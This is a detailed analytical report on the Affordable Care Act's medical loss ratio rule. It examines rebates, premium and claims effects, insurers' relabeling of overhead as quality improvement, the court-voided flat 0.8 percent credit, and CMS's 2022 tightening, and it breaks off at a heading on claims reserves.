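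Both studies found that overhead fell. The disagreement is over how much of the drop the rule caused. Counting the whole drop as a benefit to consumers assumes that overhead would not have fallen without the rule and that insurers passed the savings on. GAO's interviews give some reason to doubt this. All eight insurers it spoke to, which had between 70,000 and 7 million members each, had raised premiums since 2011. Five said their reasons were largely unrelated to the minimum ratio, and three said it was one of several factors. Four had recently changed what they paid agents and brokers, but only one called the rule a main reason.

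GAO acknowledged that eight interviews can't represent the whole industry, and an insurer's own explanation of its prices isn't strong evidence. GAO's figures cover two years, both after the rule took effect, and the analysis had no comparison group of insurers outside the rule, so it can't separate the rule's effect from everything else that changed.

Going back further creates another problem, because the change of formula alone could make an insurer's reported ratio jump in 2011. If a study compared the simple loss ratio of the insurer in the worked example before the rule with its legal ratio afterwards, it would find a rise of about four points even if nothing had improved.

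### Why a fall in rebates is hard to interpret

The rule's first six years look successful when measured by compliance. CMS calculated that the share of people with individual coverage whose insurer met the minimum rose from 62.3 percent in 2011 to 95 percent in 2016. Over the same period, the share rose from 82.8 to 90.1 percent in the small-group market and from 88.6 to 96.2 percent in the large-group market.

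But individual insurers also averaged a ratio of 92.9 percent in 2016. If their overhead was still near the 15.5 percent that GAO found for 2012, they were losing about 8 percent of adjusted premiums. Their customers were getting a lot of care for their money, but insurers could not keep prices that low. Premiums rose steeply in 2018, and the record rebates followed.

Rebates can fall for very different reasons. The insurer in the worked example has $370 million of counted spending and $480 million of adjusted premiums, and it owes $14 million based on a single year's results. Ignoring any effect on its taxes, any one of the changes below would raise its ratio to exactly 80 percent and eliminate its rebate.

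| What changes | Counted spending | Adjusted premiums | Result for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer cuts overhead by $17.5 million and lowers premiums to match | $370 million | $462.5 million | Lower premiums for the same care |
| Hospitals raise their prices, which adds $14 million to claims | $384 million | $480 million | The same care and no rebate |
| The insurer underprices its policies by $17.5 million | $370 million | $462.5 million | Lower premiums until the insurer raises them again |
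| The insurer reports $14 million of existing overhead as quality improvement | $384 million | $480 million | The same care and no rebate |

Supporters of the rule hoped for the first of these four cases. The national rebate total would fall by $14 million in each of them, so it can't show which one occurred.

Most of the evidence suggests that the actual declines in rebates happened because claims rose faster than premiums. GAO's figures show this for the individual market in 2012, and McGough and colleagues explain the fall after 2021 the same way. The low estimate for 2026 is also consistent with this explanation. GAO's data do show some real savings on overhead, but these were small compared with the swings in claims and pricing.

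Rebates also depend heavily on the formula. GAO recalculated the first two rounds as if the ratio had left out insurers' payments to outside agents and brokers, a change the agents' industry wanted. Rebates for 2011 would have fallen from $1.1 billion to $272 million, and small-group rebates would have fallen by 91 percent. The calculation assumed that insurers changed nothing else, so customers would have paid the same premiums for the same care and received about a quarter of the refunds.

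The totals also omit anything an insurer does to avoid owing a rebate. For example, a company that expects to fall short of the required ratio can lower its premiums for the following year, which saves its customers money. To measure that saving, researchers must estimate what the company would have charged without the rule.

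## Did the rule lower premiums?

Economists have estimated the rule's effect on premiums by comparing insurers that were below the minimum before 2011 with insurers that already met it. Once the rule took effect, the first group raised their ratios, mostly by paying more in claims. Their premiums may have dipped in the first year, but by the third year the estimated effect was less than 1 percent.

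The formula itself helps explain this result, because it can reward an insurer for letting its costs rise.

### A limit in percent instead of dollars

The rule limits the share of premiums that an insurer can keep for overhead and profit, but it doesn't limit the dollar amount. An insurer that spends more on claims can therefore charge more and keep more. The most it can collect without owing a rebate is:

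> Adjusted premiums = counted spending ÷ minimum ratio

With a minimum of 80 percent, an insurer at the limit can collect another $1.25 in premiums for each extra dollar of spending that counts toward the ratio, which leaves 25 cents more for overhead and profit. With a minimum of 85 percent, it can collect about $1.18, which leaves about 18 cents.

Suppose an insurer charges $100 and spends $77 of it on care. Under an 80 percent minimum, it can charge only $96.25 if its spending stays the same. If its spending rises to $80, it can still charge $100, and at $82 it can charge $102.50, which is more than before the rule. The rule therefore lowers premiums only if the insurer holds down its spending on care, and the rule weakens its reason to do so.

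### Three ways to close a gap

Without the rule, the insurer in the worked example would have $110 million for overhead and profit. The table shows how much it would have for these under the rule if it kept the same customers.

| What the insurer does | Adjusted premiums | Counted spending | Rebate | Left for overhead and profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the rebate | $480 million | $370 million | $14 million | $96 million |
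| Cuts premiums | $462.5 million | $370 million | $0 | $92.5 million |
| Lets claims rise | $480 million | $384 million | $0 | $96 million |

Cutting premiums costs the insurer the most, because it has to give up $17.5 million in premiums to avoid a $14 million rebate. A cut makes sense only if the lower price attracts enough new customers.

The insurer keeps the same $96 million whether it lets claims rise or pays the rebate, but letting claims rise may also save it the expense of holding them down. Suppose the insurer spends $5 million a year negotiating with hospitals and reviewing treatments, which keeps claims $14 million lower. Without the rule, this work adds $9 million to profit. Under the rule, the insurer refunds the $14 million to its customers, so stopping the work would save it $5 million.

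Harrington predicted in 2013 that the rule would weaken cost control. He was less sure about premiums. Some insurers might lower them, but others might raise them and plan to pay rebates in most years. The extra premiums would cover claims if they turned out unexpectedly high, and otherwise the insurer would refund the excess to customers.

Random variation in claims makes this strategy more attractive. Regulators set the credibility adjustment so that a small insurer aiming for exactly 80 percent would still owe a rebate about one year in four by chance. Harrington argued that the real risk was higher, because the calculation assumed insurers knew the underlying pattern of medical costs when they set prices.

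### The same problem in utility regulation

In 1962, the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson analyzed a similar incentive in public utilities whose regulators let them earn a set return on the capital they invested. If that return is higher than the cost of raising the capital, a utility can increase its profit by buying more buildings and equipment than it needs. Cost-based regulation, which ties what a company may charge or keep to the costs it reports, generally has this weakness.

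Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, show that the medical loss ratio rule leads to the same equations as Averch and Johnson's analysis, with medical care as the only input. They then let the insurer choose how hard to work at lowering its costs. An insurer constrained by the minimum ratio puts in less effort, and its total claims rise. Its premiums could rise or fall, because the minimum lowers the premium it can charge at any given level of costs, but weaker cost control raises those costs and therefore the permitted premium.

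Utility regulators can stop a company from charging customers for unjustified costs. Health insurers face no such review under the rule, as the American Economic Association's *Capping health insurers' profit margins* (2019) explains. A CMS auditor checks whether a payment was really a claim, but not whether the insurer paid too much.

According to Harrington, many utility regulators eventually switched to price caps, which limit how fast a company can raise its prices and let it keep whatever it saves by cutting costs. The medical loss ratio rule works a little like a price cap for an insurer well above the minimum ratio, which can also keep its savings. Once its ratio falls to the minimum, any further savings on claims go back to its customers.

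Competition could remove the incentive to let costs rise. The rule might permit an insurer to charge $102.50, but its customers would leave if a rival sold the same coverage for $97. Strong competition would also tend to keep ratios above the minimum, because no insurer could charge much more than its costs.

However, few individual markets were that competitive before the ACA. In Cicala and colleagues' data for 2005 to 2010, the average customer lived in a state with about four insurers. The markets scored 0.59 on a concentration index on which 1 is a monopoly, and the Department of Justice considers anything above 0.25 highly concentrated.

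The minimum also mattered most where competition was weakest. *Is the Medical Loss Ratio a Good Target Measure for Regulation* (Karaca-Mandic, Abraham and Simon, 2015) studied the individual market before the ACA. According to the summary in *Medical Loss Ratio Regulation and Insurer Pricing* (Zhao, 2021), it found that the ratio was a good measure of the gap between insurers' prices and costs, and that the ratio was significantly lower where one insurer had a monopoly than where two or more competed. This supports Congress's decision to treat a low ratio as a warning sign. But it also means that many of the insurers below the minimum could let their costs rise with little to fear from rivals.

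### What insurers did after 2011

Many insurers in the individual market had to make changes to comply with the rule. *Regulating the Medical Loss Ratio* (Abraham and Karaca-Mandic, 2011) estimated that 29 percent of them, counting each company separately in each state, would have had ratios below the 80 percent minimum in 2009 under the ACA's definition. Those insurers covered 32 percent of the market's members. In nine states, at least half of the insurers would have fallen short.

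*Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala and colleagues, *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, 2019) examines how these insurers responded. A 2018 draft gives the same main results with more detail. The study follows the same companies for six years before the rule and three years after it, using annual reports they filed with the NAIC from 2005 through 2013. The data leave out most insurers in California, and the study dropped companies with fewer than 1,000 members.

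The study used the simple loss ratio because the quality improvement and tax figures in the legal formula weren't available for most years before the rule. Some insurers that would have met the minimum under the legal formula therefore appeared to fall below it. Misclassifying them would tend to make the estimated effects too small.

The economists averaged each insurer's ratio from 2006 through 2010 and compared it with the new minimum. They averaged five years because an insurer with one unusually low ratio would probably report a higher one the next year even without a new law. They then measured how the insurers below the minimum changed after 2010, compared with the other insurers and with both groups' earlier trends.

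Before the rule, insurers below the minimum in the individual market had an average ratio of 71 percent, compared with 87 percent for the rest. The insurers below the minimum charged about 10 percent less per member, but their claims were 27 percent lower. The next table shows the rule's estimated effect on them.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loss ratio, in percentage points | +6.6 | +8.2 | +9.4 | +7.3 |
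| Claims per member | +4.8% | +9.5% | +11.2% | +6.8% |
| Premiums per member | −3.6% | −1.0% | −0.8% | −2.5% |

The last column comes from a separate calculation, so it isn't the average of the other three. None of the premium estimates in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero. The increase in claims over all three years is distinguishable from zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 13 percent.

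The 7.3-point rise in the ratio nearly closed the average gap of about 8 points. An insurer can raise its ratio by paying more in claims or by cutting premiums. The estimates in the table suggest that higher claims explain a little over half of the change in 2011 and more than 90 percent in 2013.

A second version of the analysis accounted for how far each insurer was below the minimum. For each percentage point below it, an insurer's claims rose by 0.7 percent over the three years, and by about 1 percent in 2013. The study therefore describes the increase as "nearly one-for-one".

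The second version also found a clearer drop in premiums. An insurer 10 points below the minimum charged about 4.5 percent less in 2011, a statistically significant drop. By 2013 the reduction was about 2 percent and no longer distinguishable from zero. Cicala and colleagues suggest that an insurer can cut its premiums quickly but needs more time to let its claims rise, after which it can return its premiums to whatever customers will pay.

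Insurers' results for employer coverage are harder to interpret. Before 2011, the NAIC data combined small and large employers, which now have different minimum ratios, so the data don't show exactly which insurers were below the minimum that applied to them. The ratio rose by 1.5 percentage points. The study estimated that claims rose by 2 percent, but the data are also consistent with no increase or with one of more than 6 percent.

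### How certain is the premium result?

The published abstract states that "Premiums were unaffected", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. In the individual market, the 95 percent confidence interval for the three-year effect runs from a cut of about 7 percent to an increase of about 2 percent. That range includes a 5 percent cut, which would have saved the average member of an affected insurer more than $100 a year.

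The result also depends on the study's assumption that earlier trends would have continued without the rule. Premiums at the affected insurers were already falling relative to those at other companies before 2011, and they stayed relatively low afterwards. The study doesn't attribute the part of that difference predicted by the earlier trend to the rule. If the trend would have ended on its own, the rule lowered premiums more than the study estimates. The assumption also affects the claims result, because claims at these insurers had been falling slightly relative to the others, and part of the estimated increase is the end of that decline.

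If an affected insurer cut its premiums and its rivals matched the cut, comparing them would show no effect. To check for this, Cicala and colleagues used the 17 states with no affected insurers as the comparison. Premiums were about 5 percent lower at affected insurers and 4 percent lower at their rivals, but neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. When they instead compared insurers within the same state and year, premiums at affected insurers were 3.5 percent higher, but that estimate is also too imprecise to rely on.

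The finding that claims increased was more robust. The increase was about 15 percent when the study compared insurers within the same state and year, and also when it weighted insurers equally rather than by size. It was 9.6 percent in a test designed to correct for errors in identifying which insurers were below the minimum. The comparison with the 17 unaffected states gave about 6 percent, although that estimate falls just short of statistical significance.

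Cicala and colleagues seem to have been wrong to treat nonprofit insurers as exempt from the minimum and put all of them in the comparison group. The regulation includes a special tax deduction for tax-exempt insurers, which they would hardly need if the formula did not apply to them. The comparison group therefore probably included some insurers that the rule affected. This doesn't appear to have produced the main result, because leaving out nonprofits altogether gave an increase in claims of 7.9 percent and a change in premiums of −1.9 percent.

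Despite these problems, the study is a better guide to premiums than CMS's savings estimates. According to Cicala and colleagues, CMS took insurers' current claims and estimated what premiums would have been if the old, lower ratios still applied. Under this method, a rise in claims counts as a saving. Suppose the insurer in the worked example closes its gap by letting claims rise by $14 million. Its counted spending would then be $384 million, which at its old ratio of 77.1 percent would have required premiums of about $498 million. By this method, the rule would have saved customers about $18 million, even though they still pay the same $480 million.

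### What the higher claims paid for

If customers paid about the same premiums and insurers paid out 7 percent more in claims, customers may still have gained, depending on where the extra money went.

Claims may have risen because the affected insurers attracted sicker members. Other parts of the ACA took effect at about the same time, including a requirement to let young adults stay on their parents' policies until 26. But Cicala and colleagues found no clear increase in enrollment at the affected insurers, and their data made growth of more than about 20 percent unlikely. Even with growth that large, the new members would have had to cost 42 percent more than existing ones to explain the rise in claims. Young adults generally cost less, so this seems unlikely.

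Insurers may also have offered better coverage. Suppose a patient has $3,000 in medical bills and pays the first $1,000. If the insurer lowers the patient's share to $800, its claims rise 10 percent, from $2,000 to $2,200, even though the care and its price are the same. Cicala and colleagues measured what insurers paid, not total spending on care, so this change would look the same in their data as a hospital raising its prices.

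In the simplest version of their model, the insurer can't influence medical costs. The minimum forces it to lower the price of each dollar of coverage, so customers buy more coverage, and both claims and total premiums rise. Higher claims therefore don't prove waste, because they can also occur when the rule gives customers more for their money, even if their premiums don't fall.

The worst explanation for customers is that insurers became less careful about costs. They might have accepted higher prices from hospitals and drug companies, or approved more low-value care. An insurer whose parent company also owns clinics has another reason to accept high prices.

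Some evidence supports this explanation. Administrative spending per member at the affected insurers fell by about 18 percent in 2011 and 19 percent in 2012, relative to other companies. The model predicts such cuts, because part of this spending pays for negotiating prices and managing care. However, detailed data on overhead began only in 2010, so there is just one year before the rule for comparison. The estimated reduction shrank to 3.5 percent in 2013, when the effect on claims was largest. Administrative spending also includes advertising and salaries, which an insurer could cut without paying hospitals more.

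Cicala and colleagues thought that better coverage and weaker cost control probably both contributed to the rise in claims, but they had no data on deductibles or other patient costs that could separate the two. They therefore made no claim about whether the rule left people better or worse off overall. Better coverage is itself a mixed benefit, because people with more generous insurance sometimes use care that is worth less to them than it costs. Marone told the American Economic Association that the rise in claims was so large that "in all likelihood" some of it reduced what patients paid out of pocket, which is a reasonable guess but not something the study measured.

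### Insurers above the minimum

An 80 percent minimum might also affect insurers that already exceed it. An insurer at 88 percent could decide to keep more of its premiums and still comply.

Callaghan, Plummer and Wempe (2020), in *Health Insurers' Claims and Premiums Under the Affordable Care Act*, looked for this in insurers' CMS filings for 2011 through 2015. Their data covered more than 2,000 plans, counting each insurer's business in each state and market separately. They found that plans below the minimum raised their ratios and plans above it lowered theirs. They concluded that the plans above the minimum were using their "cushions" to increase profits while usually still meeting the requirement.

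Of the plans below the minimum in a given year, 52 percent later met it. Of the plans that met the minimum in a given year, 14 percent later fell below it. If 79 out of 100 plans meet the minimum, as GAO found for 2012, about 11 of the other 21 would rise above it and about 11 of the 79 would fall below, so the share of plans in compliance would barely change.

Chance would produce some of the same pattern. A plan with unusually high claims one year will often have lower claims the next, and its ratio will fall toward the average even if its managers do nothing. Callaghan and colleagues had no comparable data from before 2011, so they couldn't check whether ratios had moved the same way without a federal minimum. Their study is good evidence that ratios moved toward the minimum from both sides, but weaker evidence that the minimum caused this.

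Average ratios still rose over the period, by 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points a year depending on the market and whether the insurer paid taxes. According to Zhao's summary of the study, most of the increase came from higher claims, as Cicala and colleagues had found.

Some of the change may be due to which plans stayed in business. The number of plans in the data fell from 2,075 in 2011 to 1,748 in 2015, with for-profit plans down 20 percent. For-profit plans had started with lower ratios, so their departure alone would have raised the average ratio. Harrington had warned that the rule could drive out smaller insurers and leave the market more concentrated. But Callaghan and colleagues attribute the decline to the general risk and uncertainty of the new markets, and their figures can't show how many companies left because of the minimum ratio.

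### After the 2014 reforms

Cicala and colleagues ended their study period in 2013 because the individual market changed so much the following year. The ACA's exchanges opened, insurers had to cover a standard set of benefits, and they could no longer charge people more for being sick. By 2013, the rule had also only just begun to use a three-year average of insurers' loss ratios. The results are therefore stronger evidence about the rule's first years than about how insurers behave now.

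Some of the changes probably made it harder for insurers to raise claims by improving coverage. Exchange plans come in standard categories, from bronze to platinum, based on the share of medical costs they cover. An insurer can't make a silver plan much more generous without moving it into another category. To raise claims from the same plan and members, it has to pay higher prices or allow more care.

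Zhao studied how prices might respond, using data on 306 insurers that sold plans on the federally run exchanges from 2014 through 2017. In her model, insurers bargain with hospitals and doctors over prices and then set their premiums. An insurer that won very low prices could fall below the minimum ratio and have to cut its premiums or give up some of the discount, so it has less to gain from bargaining hard.

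She used the model to estimate what would happen under different rules. When medical prices were held at the level insurers would have negotiated without the minimum, the minimum made insurance more affordable and more people had coverage. When insurers could renegotiate prices, however, the minimum raised medical prices and premiums. Insurers made about the same profit, and patients paid more out of pocket.

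These are simulations that rest on some strong simplifications. Zhao had no data on the prices insurers negotiated, so she inferred them from premiums and other information. She also treated all the hospitals and doctors in a market as a single provider. Because the exchanges opened after the minimum took effect, she had no earlier period for comparison. Her results show that weaker bargaining could cancel out the savings on premiums, but they are not direct evidence that it did.

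The minimum also didn't affect many individual insurers for part of this period, because high claims pushed their ratios well above it and caused them to lose money. In Zhao's exchange data, ratios did not cluster just above 80 percent, as they might have if many companies were aiming for the minimum.

That changed when insurers raised their prices to recover from the losses. According to a Commonwealth Fund (2019) issue brief, state regulators let insurers set premiums to target the minimum ratio. As a result, premiums rose by an average of about 25 percent in 2017 and 30 percent in 2018, faster than the claims insurers expected to pay. Insurers had other reasons to raise prices, including the loss of the cost-sharing payments, and some increase was necessary to cover their costs. But in those years regulators had a reason to accept higher premiums because of the minimum ratio, since an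 insurer could point out that its prices still met the federal standard.

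## Do insurers reclassify overhead as quality improvement?

Some insurers have reported marketing, lobbying and office costs as quality improvement, according to CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2023* (2022), a regulation that tightened the rules on this spending. Where CMS examiners found such overhead, it had inflated reported quality improvement spending by a third to a half. But quality improvement takes up less than 1 percent of premiums, so reclassification on this scale changes an insurer's medical loss ratio by only a fraction of a percentage point.

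Reclassification means reporting spending under a heading that counts toward the ratio, without changing what the money pays for. Insurers can do this more easily with quality improvement than with most claims, because they decide which of their activities improve care. AI developers would face a similar decision under a safety share.

### Activities with more than one purpose

Congress required insurers to report what they spend on improving quality but didn't specify which activities qualify. HHS wrote the five categories and the list of exclusions. It also left room for new ideas, and the California Health Care Foundation's *Medical Loss Ratio Resources* (2016) describes quality improvement as activities that "allow for future innovations".

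The difficulty is that one activity can help patients and the insurer at the same time.

| Activity | How it can help patients | How it can help the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse hotline | Advice on whether a symptom needs urgent care | Fewer emergency visits to pay for, and a selling point for employers |
| Care management | Support for people with chronic illnesses | Fewer hospital stays |
| Data system | Finds patients who have missed a test | Processes bills and finds ways to save money |
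| Bonuses to doctors | Reward better care | Reward cheaper care |

Vendors know that the quality improvement label is valuable to insurers. In a 2021 marketing paper, *Pandemic induced medical loss ratio opportunities*, the actuarial consulting firm Milliman told insurers that spending on many of its data products could count toward the ratio. It also promised that the software would find cost savings and ways to improve care. An insurer might buy it for either reason, and only the insurer knows which mattered more.

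Reviews of whether a treatment is necessary raise the same problem. In 2022, a commenter asked CMS to set clear limits on when insurers could count these reviews as quality improvement. CMS agreed that some review programs aim to contain costs, but it kept the existing rule and relied on its examiners to check what insurers reported.

Others besides insurers have wanted a broader category. Commenters on the 2022 regulation asked CMS to count accessible examination equipment for people with disabilities and programs that address social barriers to care. Both are worth paying for, but each addition would give examiners another boundary to check. CMS added neither to the definition, though it noted that some of this spending could already count.

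### What relabeling is worth

If the insurer in the worked example reclassifies $5 million of its existing overhead as quality improvement, its rebate falls from $14 million to $9 million, and nothing changes for its patients. The table compares this with spending a new $5 million on a real program, assuming the program doesn't affect claims.

| | No change | Relabels $5 million of overhead | Spends a new $5 million on quality |
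|---|---|---|---|
| Counted spending | $370 million | $375 million | $375 million |
| Ratio | 77.1 percent | 78.1 percent | 78.1 percent |
| Rebate | $14 million | $9 million | $9 million |
| Left for overhead and profit | $96 million | $101 million | $96 million |

The real program costs the insurer nothing, because every dollar it spends would otherwise have gone to rebates. This is how the rule encourages quality improvement. But relabeling overhead makes the insurer $5 million richer and requires no hiring.

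If the program lowers claims, the insurer has to refund those savings as well. An insurer above the minimum has no rebate to avoid, so it gains nothing from relabeling overhead.

### Spending near the minimum

If insurers use quality improvement expenses to avoid rebates, the amount they report should depend on how their medical loss ratio compares with the minimum. *Health insurers' use of quality improvement expenses* (Born, Sirmans and Steinorth, 2023) looked for this pattern in group-market insurers' financial filings from 2010 to 2018.

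The study combined two statistical methods, regression discontinuity and regression kink. The first compares companies just below the minimum ratio with companies just above it. The two groups should be similar in most ways, so a jump in reported quality spending at the minimum would suggest that the minimum caused it. The second tests for a change in slope at the minimum, such as spending that rises up to that point and falls after it.

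Born and colleagues found that, after the rule took effect, reported quality spending rose with the loss ratio up to the required minimum, jumped at the minimum, and declined above it. The decline makes sense because an insurer that already complies doesn't need to report more quality spending.

The rise below the minimum is harder to explain. An extra dollar of quality spending cuts the rebate by a dollar whether an insurer is one point short or ten, so the formula gives both the same incentive. Insurers just short of the minimum may try harder because they can avoid rebates altogether, along with the cost and embarrassment of sending them.

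The jump is good evidence that insurers respond to the minimum. But a regression discontinuity works best when companies can't choose which side of the cutoff they are on, and insurers can influence this, partly through quality spending. The jump therefore probably shows which insurers used the quality category to reach the minimum, not how reaching it changed their spending. The data also include only one year before the rule, which limits the comparison with earlier behavior.

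The pattern alone doesn't show whether insurers relabeled existing spending or did more to improve quality. If one insurer hires 20 nurses to reach the minimum and another relabels the salaries of 20 people it already employs, both report more spending on quality improvement. Telling them apart requires looking at what the money paid for.

### What examiners found

CMS examiners look for overhead reported as quality improvement, and they can ask for the records behind each expense. CMS reported that some insurers counted only direct costs, such as the salaries of staff who did the quality work, while others added a share of general overhead, including office space and computer systems they would have needed anyway. Some counted the cost of marketing their quality programs to customers, setting prices for them, or calculating how much they had spent on quality.

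Many insurers had no accurate way to measure how much of an indirect cost belonged to quality improvement, so they often divided it arbitrarily. If overhead had inflated the $5 million in quality spending reported by the insurer in the worked example by 41.5 percent, the midpoint of the range examiners found, only about $3.5 million would be real. Removing the rest would raise the insurer's rebate from $14 million to about $15.5 million.

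Insurers can overstate their quality spending even when they don't need the excess to comply. The accounting firm Myers and Stauffer (2023) audited Medicaid insurers in Iowa for the year ending June 2021. It lowered reported quality spending from $55.4 million to $47.8 million at Amerigroup Iowa and from $46.7 million to $36.8 million at Iowa Total Care. But it also raised each company's claims by far more than it cut from quality spending. Both companies exceeded the state's 89 percent minimum without the extra quality spending, so poor accounting is at least as likely an explanation as evasion.

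The confusion has continued in Medicaid. CMS's *Ohio Medicaid Managed Care Medical Loss Ratio Audit* (2025) recommended that Ohio revise its instructions to insurers on which quality expenses to include.

CMS examiners found some provider bonus contracts that had little purpose except avoiding rebates. These contracts paid doctors or hospitals a "bonus" whenever the insurer's ratio fell below a set level, such as the legal minimum, or its profits exceeded a set amount, regardless of how well patients were treated. Because provider bonuses count as claims, these payments raised the ratio without appearing under quality improvement.

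Under such a contract, the insurer in the worked example could pay a hospital group the $14 million it would otherwise refund to customers. It would gain little from paying an unrelated group, but much more from paying one owned by its own parent company. CMS noted that the incentive was particularly strong under common ownership, and that some of the bonuses went to a parent holding company that treated no patients.

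In some cases, these payments inflated an insurer's paid claims by 30 to 40 percent, according to Davenport's *Questionable Quality Improvement Expenses Drive Proposed Changes to Medical Loss Ratio Reporting*, an analysis from Georgetown University. Davenport found no mention of such bonuses in the examination reports CMS had published by then, the latest from 2017, so outsiders couldn't see which insurers had done this or how much they had avoided paying.

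CMS can't easily find the contracts either. Insurers report one total for provider bonuses in each state and market, and they don't have to describe what triggers the payments. An unusually large total might be a sign of a problem, but an examiner has to read the contracts to confirm it.

### The flat 0.8 percent option

For a few years, insurers could claim credit for quality improvement without tracking what they spent on it. A 2018 HHS rule let them report 0.8 percent of premiums instead of their actual spending, starting with the 2017 reporting year. HHS chose that figure because insurers had reported an average of about 0.7 percent in 2011 and 0.8 percent in each year from 2012 through 2015. It argued that detailed tracking took a lot of effort and that the averages hardly changed.

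HHS also believed that some insurers did quality improvement work but didn't report it because the paperwork cost more than the credit was worth. A flat figure could make the ratio more accurate for those insurers.

Because each insurer could choose its method, a company that spent more than 0.8 percent could keep reporting its actual costs, while one that spent less could claim the flat amount. The errors would therefore favor insurers.

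In the worked example, 0.8 percent of premiums is $4 million. An insurer of that size with no quality programs could cut its rebate by $4 million, and one that spent $3 million could claim an extra $1 million. Neither would get extra credit for new quality spending until its total passed $4 million. The option also didn't stop relabeling, since an insurer that had inflated its quality costs above 0.8 percent could keep reporting them.

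HHS estimated that the option would reduce rebates by about $23 million. Commenters called it a loophole and warned that it would favor insurers that invested nothing in quality. HHS replied that insurers would still want healthier members because they have lower medical bills.

Several cities, led by Columbus, Ohio, challenged this and other parts of the 2018 rule. In *City of Columbus v. Cochran*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2021) struck down the flat option. The statute requires an insurer to report the percentage of premiums that it "expends" on quality, and the court held that this means the amount it actually spent. The plaintiffs had argued that a flat credit effectively lowered the minimum from 80 to 79.2 percent and bypassed the procedure Congress had set for changing it.

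The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland accepted that HHS had adequate evidence for its reasons, including the steady averages. But it found that HHS hadn't properly considered the objections or the American Academy of Actuaries' proposal that insurers continue to report their actual total quality spending but stop sorting it into five categories. As for insurers' existing incentives to keep members healthy, the court pointed out that Congress had created the ratio to encourage quality spending, so Congress evidently didn't think those incentives were enough.

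The Academy's proposal was the better compromise. It would have removed some paperwork without giving credit to insurers that did no quality work, although examiners would still have had to check for relabeled overhead. A compulsory flat credit would have ended the tracking and relabeling, but also any reward for real quality work. Congress could have achieved the same thing by setting a lower minimum for claims alone.

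HHS removed the option starting with the 2020 reporting year. In 2022, a commenter asked CMS to restore it, and CMS declined, citing the court's decision.

### The 2022 rule

Once insurers were itemizing their costs again, CMS narrowed what they could count as quality improvement. Its 2022 regulation allows only expenses "directly related" to activities that improve care. An insurer can count the salary of an employee who does quality work, in proportion to the time spent on it. It can also count software designed mainly for quality work, such as a program for reporting standard quality measures.

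An insurer can't count general office space, executives' salaries, company parties or office wall art as quality improvement. CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2023 Final Rule* (2022), a summary of the regulation, also lists mainframe computers that insurers use primarily to process claims among the excluded expenses. A general software license is overhead too, even if the person using it works part of the time on quality.

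Most commenters supported the change, but some objected that quality staff need offices, equipment and computers, and that insurers should be able to count a proportionate share of those costs. CMS answered that an insurer would have most of these costs even if it did no quality work. That is true for an insurer with a few nurses in a large headquarters, but less convincing for one that employs hundreds of nurses and rents space for them. The limit probably undercounts the cost of some real programs, but examiners no longer have to decide whether an insurer divided its rent fairly.

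CMS accepted one of the objections. Commenters pointed out that health insurance and retirement contributions are part of what an employee costs, and the final regulation counts these benefits in the same proportion as salary.

Others wanted to count the overhead and profit of outside companies that run quality programs. They warned that insurers would otherwise avoid hiring experts, and noted that the profit of a doctor's practice counts as part of a claim. CMS replied that quality improvement is the insurer's own job, unlike treating patients, which is a doctor's, so a vendor that takes it over should follow the same accounting rules as the insurer. Without this limit, an insurer could get overhead counted as quality spending by paying someone else to do the work.

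The 2022 regulation also required provider bonuses to be tied to measurable clinical or quality standards to count as claims. Commenters worried that this would discourage contracts that share savings with doctors who keep costs down. CMS confirmed that a bonus can include shared savings if it also depends on those standards. Insurers can still pay other kinds of bonuses, but they can't count them toward the ratio.

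One commenter asked for an exception for payments that keep doctors and hospitals solvent in an emergency such as the pandemic. The request was reasonable, because such payments can preserve patients' access to care without rewarding performance. CMS left the question for later guidance.

Some commenters asked for more time. CMS applied the limit on quality expenses from the 2021 reporting year, but promised that until the following year it would not penalize insurers that made a good-faith effort to comply. It refused to delay the bonus standard because it considered the bonuses in question already improper.

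When HHS (2022) proposed the changes, it estimated that removing indirect costs would bring customers about $49.8 million a year in higher rebates or lower premiums. Based on how often examiners had found problems, it assumed that overhead inflated the quality spending reported by half of insurers with such spending by 41.5 percent. If CMS tends to examine companies whose filings look doubtful, half is too high for the industry as a whole.

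The estimate for bonuses was $12 million a year, and it relied on a weaker assumption. HHS didn't know how many insurers had improper contracts, so it treated the largest 5 percent of bonus totals (at least 1.06 percent of paid claims) as possible cases. Some of those insurers may have paid generous bonuses for good care, and some insurers with smaller totals may have hidden improper payments in them.

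### How much money is involved

The two estimates total about $62 million a year. That is 6 percent of the $1.03 billion in rebates insurers paid in 2022, and about one cent for every $100 of premiums in the three markets.

Bloomberg Law's *Insurers' 'Gaming' of Obamacare Provision Seen Boosting Premiums* (2022) reported a consensus among federal agencies, academics and employer groups that insurers were manipulating the rule in ways that kept premiums high. If so, relabeled overhead can't be the main cause, because the quality improvement category is too small. In 2011, insurers spent $2.3 billion on quality improvement, or $29 per subscriber, according to the Commonwealth Fund (2013). That was less than 1 percent of premiums, and bonuses to doctors and hospitals added another 0.35 percent. By comparison, claims were about 87 percent of premiums in GAO's data for that year.

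The averages that HHS used to justify the flat option are also evidence against widespread relabeling. If insurers had kept moving overhead into quality improvement, the reported share should have risen, but it stayed at about 0.8 percent from 2012 through 2015. Insurers could have inflated the category from the first filing, and an average can hide increases at the few companies near the minimum. Still, the industry as a whole didn't respond to the rule by relabeling a large part of its overhead.

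The benefit to patients from real quality spending is less clear. Hua and Cho found no significant association between exchange insurers' quality spending and their quality ratings in the same year. An extra $10 per member per month was associated with a rating 0.04 stars higher the following year, on a five-star scale. A delay is plausible because real programs need time to work. But $10 a month is about four times what insurers spent per subscriber in 2011, so even a large increase in spending was associated with a barely noticeable difference in ratings.

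A typical insurer reports 0.8 percent of premiums as quality improvement. If the overhead in that figure were at the midpoint of the examiners' range, it would add less than a quarter of a percentage point to the insurer's medical loss ratio. Insurers could raise the ratio far more by overstating claims. The insurer in the worked example could raise its ratio as much by overstating its claims by 1.4 percent as by inventing its entire $5 million quality budget.

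## Do insurers overstate claims estimates to avoid rebates?

Some insurers probably do. Two studies of the rule's early years found that insurers tended to overestimate their unpaid claims when an accurate estimate would have left them owing a rebate. Both estimated that customers lost at least 10 percent of rebates as a result. Because the studies compare groups of insurers, they can't show that a particular company did this on purpose.

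### How a claims reserve works

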